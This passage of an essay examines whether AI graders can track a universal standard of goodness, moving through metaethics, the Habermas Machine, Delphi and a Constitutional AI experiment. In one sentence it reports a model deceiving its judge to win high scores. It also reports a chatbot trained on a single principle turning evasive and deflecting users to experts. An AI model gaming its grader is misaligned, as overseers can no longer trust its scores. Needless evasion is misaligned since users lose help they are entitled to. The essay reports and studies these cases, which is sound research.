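Some people also care what other people's models write. Sen's best-known example has a prude, a libertine and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only whether he himself reads the book, the libertine will read it, though both men would prefer that the prude did. Sen proved in 1970 that no procedure can handle every set of preferences, respect unanimity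 and also let at least two people each decide even one private matter. Most defenders of personal choice would give up unanimity here, arguing that neither man's reading is the other's business. The town can't use that argument, because whatever it builds will stand in front of everybody's house.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a system for group decisions that keeps people's preferences separate until a voting rule combines them. The research team, led from Google DeepMind, named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate agreement comes from people reasoning together.

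A small group receives a political question, and each member privately writes an opinion. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A reward model then predicts how each member would rank the drafts, given what that person wrote. The system uses a voting rule, the Schulze method, to combine the predicted rankings and shows the group the winner. Members write criticisms, which the language model uses to draft revised statements, and the system selects one in the same way.

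Unlike a pooled grader, the Schulze method always picks an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes, so "The Log" would stay ahead of "The Visit" however many copies of "The Visit" anyone added. In the flood cycle, the method produces a tie, as the Bradley–Terry model did. It is still subject to Arrow's theorem and, like Borda's rule, violates the independence condition. But the designers chose the method openly and could replace it without retraining the model that predicts each person's ranking.

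The study's 5,734 British participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator about 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups became less divided after using the machine, but people who only exchanged opinions did not. Participants rated the final statements themselves, so the results don't depend on the reward model's predictions. The 56% preference is modest, though, and the human mediators were participants, not professionals.

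Group approval also doesn't guarantee a good decision. A statement that the town should protect every home at reasonable cost might please everyone without settling anything, and the machine doesn't check whether the opinions it combines are true. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. The participants wrote to a machine and never had to persuade one another, which fits poorly with Habermas's own ideas about deliberation. Defenders can answer that most citizens never take part in a well-run assembly, and that a machine could offer thousands of them something better than a comment section.

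Researchers have built several systems similar to the machine. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* lists some that represent individuals in collective decisions or help groups discuss an issue, and finds relatively little work that tests whether they succeed. In 2023, Sara Fish and colleagues proposed producing a short list of statements instead of one, so that every large enough group has a statement it supports. For the flood plans, that would probably mean three statements. Together they would describe the town's views more accurately than any compromise, but the council would still have to choose a plan.

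### Which kinds of universality remain

A universal method can still work for both stories and flood plans if a laboratory learns to predict each person's preferences separately and then combines them by a rule it has chosen. The laboratory can't leave the choice of rule to the method. When the data include the copy of "The Visit", Borda's rule and the Schulze method pick different winners from the same readers' preferences, and pooling comparisons into a Bradley–Terry model in effect chooses Borda's rule.

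A universal grader also looks possible, as long as whoever sets the task specifies whose standard applies and the grader is allowed to decline to rank two answers. This claim is weaker than the one in the press reports.

Arrow's theorem doesn't refute a universal standard, because it concerns only standards built from people's rankings. Someone can accept the theorem and still think that moving the lowest streets inland is unjust, however many residents want it. Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist is a more serious objection. A measure that ranks answers in every domain has to rank those two careers, and if they are incomparable or on a par, any ranking it gives is false. If the comparison is merely vague, there could still be a universal standard that is indefinite in borderline cases. It would rank Milton above Ogilby but leave Nina to decide for herself.

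## Can goodness be verified at all? The metaethical objections

A standard that ranks Milton above Ogilby for every judge needs something to make that ranking right, and several philosophers have argued that nothing could. Their arguments belong to metaethics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, this field studies what morality is, while the rest of ethics studies what is moral. Metaethics covers whether there are moral facts and how people could learn about them. The same questions arise about the value of novels and careers.

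### Ayer: nothing to observe

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer held that a sentence states something only if it is true by definition or if some possible observation would count for or against it. This is the verification principle. Applied to the sea wall, it gives a short argument:

1. A sentence that isn't true by definition states something only if some observation could count for or against it.
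2. "The town ought to build the wall" isn't true by definition, and no observation could count for or against it.
3. So the sentence states nothing, and a verifier has nothing to check.

According to Ayer, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money. The rest expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would. He still saw a point in moral arguments, because people who argue about a flood wall mostly argue about flood levels and costs, which observation can settle. But if they agreed about all the facts and still had different values, Ayer thought they would have no arguments left.

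The usual reply applies premise 1, the verification principle, to itself. The principle doesn't seem true by definition, since people who understand it reject it, and no observation could count for or against it. By its own test, then, it states nothing. Ayer later treated it as a proposed definition, but nobody has to adopt a definition, least of all one that decides in advance that ethics states nothing. The principle's failure removes one reason for thinking that value claims can't state facts, but it doesn't prove that they do, and Ayer's idea that they express attitudes has outlasted the principle.

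### Moore: the open question

*Principia Ethica*, the source of Moore's organic unities, also contains an argument against identifying goodness with anything a grader could measure. Suppose a laboratory defines a good story as one that 90% of attentive readers would recommend. A critic can agree that a story has this property and still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas nobody who understands the words can sensibly ask whether a bachelor is unmarried.

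1. If being good and having some measured property were the same thing, nobody who understood the words could sensibly ask whether something with the property is good.
2. People can sensibly ask this about any measured property.
3. So being good isn't the same thing as having any measured property.

Premise 1 looks false when applied to chemistry. In 1700 people knew what "water" meant, but what water was made of was still an open question. Water was H₂O all along, and chemists discovered this by experiment, not by thinking about the word. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property, and the question would be open only because the inquiry isn't finished.

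The comparison with water is limited because chemists agreed about which samples were water long before they knew its composition, whereas readers agree about which samples of writing are good only in easy cases. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a further problem in the 1990s with a thought experiment. Travellers visit a planet where people use the word "water" for a different liquid that looks the same, and they decide that the word means something else there. People on the planet also use "good" to guide their choices, as we do, but apply it to things with a different natural property. If the travellers argued with them about whether to break a promise, they would think they disagreed about what is good rather than about what the word means. "Good" therefore doesn't seem to pick out a natural property in the way "water" does.

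Even if Moore's argument fails as a proof, auditors of a grader rely on what premise 2 describes. The Meta and Yale researchers caught their model deceiving its judge because they read outputs with high scores and asked whether they were any good. If they had defined quality as a high score from the grader, they would have had no reason to ask.

### Mackie: disagreement and strangeness

J. L. Mackie agreed that moral sentences make claims, but he argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that these claims are never true, because they presuppose objective values and there aren't any. This position is called error theory.

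1. If something is objectively good, everyone has a reason to pursue it, whatever they happen to want.
2. Facts that gave everyone such reasons would be unlike anything else we know of, and the way people's values vary suggests that nobody is detecting any.
3. So there are probably no such facts, and nothing is objectively good.

Mackie knew that moral disagreement proves little by itself, since scientists disagree too. He was more impressed by its pattern, and suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He also argued that objective values would be strange, because they would have to include an instruction to act, and people would need some special faculty to notice them. An ordinary fact, such as that the wall would be nine metres high, includes no instruction to build it.

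A common reply to premise 2 is that logic and science rely on facts that are just as strange. A mathematician who accepts a proof's premises and every step in it ought to accept the conclusion, even if it ruins ten years of her work. Someone who has seen a drug fail in a hundred trials ought to become less confident in it, however much he wants it to work. These requirements also hold whatever people want, and no instrument detects them. If their strangeness is a reason to reject them, then nobody ought to be persuaded by any evidence or argument, including Mackie's own argument. Terence Cuneo developed this reply at length in *The Normative Web* (2007).

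Even the best verifiers can't establish that their own rules are the right ones to reason by. The proof language Lean checks only whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones by permitted rules. Most mathematicians assume that every statement is either true or false, but a minority reject this assumption. Lean has an optional axiom from which the assumption follows, and with that axiom it accepts proofs that the minority reject. Adding rules to justify the existing ones wouldn't help, as Lewis Carroll illustrated in a dialogue published in 1895. A tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but insists on adding another premise, which says that they imply the conclusion. It then demands a premise saying that the longer list implies the conclusion, and so on without end.

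Mackie's defenders answer that whether a conclusion follows from its premises is a plain fact, and that Lean checks only that. They read "you ought to accept it" as advice for people who want true beliefs, much as "take the 9.15 train" is advice for people who want to arrive by noon.

That is a fair answer, but claims about value can be defended in the same way. "The town ought to build the wall" would be advice for people who care about later generations. A proof checker and a grader of public policy would then both depend on aims that neither can verify. The remaining difference is that nearly everyone who wants true beliefs accepts the same rules of proof, while the shopkeepers, the anglers and the inland taxpayers want different things from the coast.

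### Harman: nothing to explain

Gilbert Harman's objection, in *The Nature of Morality* (1977), is about evidence. A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." If there had been no proton, there would probably have been no trail, so the trail is evidence for the proton. Someone turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat and judges at once that this is wrong. We need the children, the cat, the fire and her upbringing to explain her judgment, but whether the act really is wrong seems to add nothing to the explanation.

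1. We have reason to believe in facts of some kind only if they help to explain what we observe.
2. Moral facts never help to explain what we observe.
3. So we have no reason to believe in moral facts, and observation can't test claims about them.

The same argument applies to fiction. If a panel prefers "The Log" to "The Visit", the words on the page and the readers' education seem to explain the preference, whether or not "The Log" is better.

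In *Moral Explanations* (1985), Nicholas Sturgeon replied to premise 2 that people use moral facts as explanations all the time, as when they say that Hitler did what he did because he was morally depraved. The wrongness of burning the cat also passes Harman's own test. If the children's act hadn't been wrong, it would have had to be a different act, such as cremating a cat that was already dead, and the observer wouldn't have condemned it. Harman gets a different result only by imagining the same act without the wrongness, but a sceptic about physics could just as well imagine the same trail without the proton.

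Peter Railton replies in *Moral Realism* that a society tends to produce discontent, and sometimes revolt, when it ignores the interests of a large group. If injustice consists partly in ignoring people's interests, injustice helps explain the unrest, and the history of unrest and reform is evidence about what is unjust.

Harman's supporters can say that the neglect and the hunger provide the explanation and that "unjust" only labels them. Sturgeon and Railton would answer that injustice is made up of such facts, as heat is made up of the motion of molecules, and heat still explains why ice melts. This answer works if injustice is a natural property, which Moore denied, so the reply to Harman depends on the reply to Moore.

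Other philosophers reject premise 1. David Enoch argues that we also have reason to believe in facts we can't do without when deciding how to act. Nina can't seriously ask which career to choose while believing that no answer could be better than another. But even if we have reason to believe in such facts, they might not affect anything a laboratory could record.

### What a correct grade would track

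People who accept different parts of these arguments disagree about what a grader could get right. The boundaries between their positions are disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains that its subject can't be defined simply as the denial of moral realism. The table roughly compares the positions.

| View | What a correct grade tracks | One standard valid for every judge? | How to check a grade |
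|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | the natural facts in which goodness consists | yes | observation and theory |
| Non-naturalist realism | facts about value that aren't natural facts | yes | reflection, but no experiment |
| Relativism | the standard of some person or culture | no | study that person or culture |
| Constructivism | what people would accept after a specified kind of reasoning | only if all reasoners converge | carry out or simulate the reasoning |
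| Expressivism | no independent fact, only the attitudes behind the standard | only as a standard someone endorses for all | compare it with the endorsed standard |
| Error theory | no fact about value | no | compare it with an adopted standard |

Relativism and error theory rule out a universal standard. Non-naturalist realism, which was Moore's view, allows one but implies that no experiment could confirm it. Researchers could compare the grader with people's most careful judgments, but if the two disagreed, they would have no independent way to tell which was right. Naturalist realism is the most encouraging view for people building graders, since it implies that research could in principle discover the standard. A response-dependent account of goodness belongs with naturalist realism if all suitable people would respond alike; otherwise it is closer to relativism.

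Constructivists disagree about whether reasoning leads everyone to the same basic standard. Christine Korsgaard argues that it does, because anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to valuing humanity. Sharon Street thinks the outcome depends on the values a person starts from, so two people could reason perfectly and end up with different standards.

If expressivism is right, a verifier can only grade work against a standard that someone has adopted, though later expressivists are less dismissive of moral claims than Ayer was. Simon Blackburn thinks that people who condemn cruelty can properly say it is true that cruelty is wrong, even for those who enjoy it, because calling this true is a way of endorsing the condemnation. Expressivists also have to explain sentences such as "If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong", which, as Peter Geach pointed out in the 1960s,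 a person can say without condemning lying. This problem matters for rubrics because they often contain conditions such as "if the advice is cruel, give it zero".

Philosophers haven't settled whether goodness is objective. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2020, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. They were almost evenly divided on whether aesthetic value is objective.

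On any of these views, a laboratory can compare grades with an adopted standard, but their proponents would respond differently when a grader and a panel of readers disagree. A realist would try to find out which of them is mistaken. A relativist would first establish whose standard the task specified. An error theorist can ask only what the laboratory wanted from the grader.

### Delphi: a crowd as the standard

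*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader for one part of ethics. Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters, predicts how people would judge everyday acts. The researchers trained it on 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white Americans recruited online. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

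Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi matched people's judgments 92.8% of the time on new examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which had seen no examples of the task. The earlier preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), shows that Delphi's figure is generous. It appears to be the average of two tests (91.2% and 94.3%) in which crowdworkers voted on whether Delphi's answers were plausible. When Delphi had to classify acts as good, bad or up to the individual, it was right 80.4% of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 40.6%, so Delphi had clearly learned a good deal about the crowdworkers' moral judgments.

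The public quickly found mistakes in Delphi's moral judgments. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful, and visitors got it to produce racist and pro-genocidal statements. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi labeled becoming a robot bad and becoming a cyborg acceptable. Delphi also labeled eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive.

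In a more systematic test, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of them, or about 105, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as claims about which rights people have in practice.

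The researchers used their own standard for this test rather than the crowd's judgments. They assumed that everyone should have every right on the list and counted any disagreement as bias. They also built a hybrid system that combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral principles, such as "do not kill". It did 3.7% better than Delphi on loaded questions from the public demonstration, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, but 2.0% worse at matching the original judgments. If the crowd's verdicts made grades correct, that loss of accuracy would only be a defect. The researchers accepted it because they thought that some errors mattered more than others and that the crowd could be wrong.

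*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) objects to training models to make ethical judgments at all, and concludes that such a model is unsafe at any accuracy. It criticizes the data, partly because not all of it concerns morality. Delphi, one such model, outputs "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice and not a moral judgment. The paper also objects that a model that answers "It's wrong" is telling the user how to behave, whatever its makers intended, whereas a survey can simply report that most people disapprove of an act.

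Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging people's moral judgments. They argue that morality is unlike guessing the weight of an ox, where a crowd's average can be very accurate because the ox has a weight and individual errors cancel out. In parts of Europe, most people are prejudiced against Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn the prejudice. Past majorities accepted slavery. Societies corrected such views through argument, but a machine that delivers the current average gives people no way to argue back.

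This is a strong case against treating a majority as the moral truth, but it doesn't show that there is no moral truth. Talat and colleagues say that discrimination against Roma is unethical even where most people favour it, so they think a majority can be mistaken. A realist can agree with this and say that Delphi had the wrong answer key. Talat and colleagues' emphasis on debate fits constructivism better, since constructivists hold that a fair process of argument helps determine what is right, and that predicting its result can't replace it.

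In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues reply to some of these points without naming their critics. They include social and medical norms on purpose, citing psychologists who doubt that people separate moral rules from other conventions. They say that Delphi describes judgments without endorsing them and isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. That fairly describes their intentions but doesn't answer the objection about how a verdict affects the person who reads it. They also used Delphi to choose between possible sentences for short stories. Readers found the resulting stories kinder and no worse written, but the experiment shows how easily a description of people's opinions becomes a standard for new work.

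Liwei Jiang, one of Delphi's makers, has moved closer to the critics' view of averaging. In *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality*, a joint talk (Jiang and Talat, 2023), she pointed out that averaging can give the same neutral score to a lie that protects a friend's feelings, which divides people, and to wearing a blue shirt, which nobody cares about. Her team's later system, Kaleido, instead lists the values, rights and duties that bear on an act and whether each counts for or against it. For the lie, it would list honesty against and well-being in favour. In a study with 613 people of varied backgrounds, participants agreed with 83% of the items in Kaleido's training data, though liberals and conservatives differed sharply on a few. GPT-4 wrote those items, so Kaleido may share its biases. Kaleido also leaves the weighing to the user, so it avoids Talat's objection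 partly by not giving the verdict that a training program would need.

### One principle for everything

Delphi's makers collected over a million verdicts. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic instead gave a model a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". This is about as close as anyone has come to training on a universal standard.

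The team generated 97,706 questions meant to reveal troubling traits, such as a stated desire for power or survival, and had a model write two answers to each. A 175-billion-parameter language model then chose the better answer according to one of nine versions of the principle, picked at random. In one version, the better answer was the one that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer; in another, it was the one less risky for humanity in the long run. The team trained a reward model on these choices, then used its scores to train a chatbot.

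The general principle worked surprisingly well. The reward model performed almost as well as one trained on rules for each specific trait, though it was weaker on the trait of insisting on its own identity, preferring the safer answer only about 60% of the time. It also recognised harmful answers better than a reward model trained on human feedback, although the questions hadn't been written to test this. The principle was much less effective with smaller models.

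After about 250 steps of training on the principle alone, the chatbot became evasive and began telling people to consult human experts. It scored as the safest of the three chatbots compared on an automatic measure of harm, but crowdworkers, who were told to penalise evasion, liked it less and less. Adding human judgments of helpfulness to the reward model fixed the problem. The final chatbot was nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained on a longer list of principles.

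These results show that a large model can apply a vague moral phrase sensibly, but they come from easy cases. The test of harmful answers used 500 pairs on which four crowdworkers had all agreed, and few people want a chatbot to seek power. Nobody tested the reward model on policy choices, such as whether a sea wall or a salt marsh is better for humanity, and the trained chatbots declined to give an opinion when asked about immigration. The nine versions of the principle could also conflict on harder questions. For example, a dam that floods one village to supply a city might promote human welfare, but it wouldn't avoid all harm.

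Kundu and colleagues acknowledge a deeper difficulty, which is that the AI system has to interpret the phrase. They expect its interpretation to depend on the text it learned from, and to vary with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that such a bias may be hard to notice before people start using the system. The phrase has nonetheless been influential, and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses a one-rule version as a baseline for robots.

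A naturalist could hope that the model's use of "best" already refers to the right property, just as "water" referred to H₂O before people knew any chemistry. A relativist would say that it refers to the values of whoever wrote most of the training text. The experiment can't show who is right, because both would expect good results where nearly everyone agrees.

### Taking a grader's word

Suppose a grader did track the right standard, and it rated a novel Nina hadn't read as magnificent. Many philosophers think she shouldn't simply accept that rating the way she would accept a thermometer's reading. Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle, set out in the 1980 edition of *Art and Its Objects*, holds that a judgment of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the work and that, except within narrow limits, one person can't pass such a judgment on to another. This would explain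 why it sounds odd to say, "It's a magnificent novel, though I've never read it."

One reply is that people pass on such judgments all the time. They choose films by their reviews, and most classicists believe Sappho's lost poems included some very good ones. Aaron Meskin suggests aesthetic testimony often fails because it is unreliable: critics disagree, and some are snobs. A grader with an excellent record would remove that obstacle. Others think a rule against borrowed opinions would still apply. C. Thi Nguyen compares art to a puzzle, where people want the right answer but would spoil the activity by looking it up. If he is right, Nina can use the grader to decide what to read, but she has to appreciate it herself.

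Moral testimony raises a different worry. Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* asks whether it would be reasonable to follow an AI adviser on how to live up to one's ethical commitments. Alison Hills discussed a similar case with a human adviser in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor enjoys meat, but a trustworthy friend tells her that eating it is wrong, and she believes him without thinking further. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this, but says she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why eating meat is wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases, such as leather or oysters. And if she gives up meat only because her friend said so, she isn't responding to whatever makes eating it wrong.

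Paulina Sliwa replies that good people often ask for moral advice, especially when they suspect that self-interest is distorting their judgment. David Enoch makes a stronger case for deferring. Suppose Eleanor would be right about moral questions 70% of the time and her adviser 90%. If she relies on herself, she triples the chance of doing wrong, from 10% to 30%, and others bear the risk while she improves her understanding.

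Enoch's argument requires Eleanor to have some reason to trust the 90% figure. A weather forecaster earns trust through a record that events have confirmed. Sarah McGrath points out that moral advisers have no such independent record, because the only way to check their answers is to make further moral judgments. Delphi's 92.8% measures agreement with a crowd. That might justify trusting Delphi about acts that nearly everyone judges alike, but Eleanor needs little help judging those.

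These objections concern the people who rely on a grader's verdicts, not the grader's use in training. An LLM judge's verdict could help them more if it came with reasons instead of only a score, as long as they examine the reasons and don't just defer to them too. If Eleanor read in a verdict that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, she could look into whether oysters suffer.
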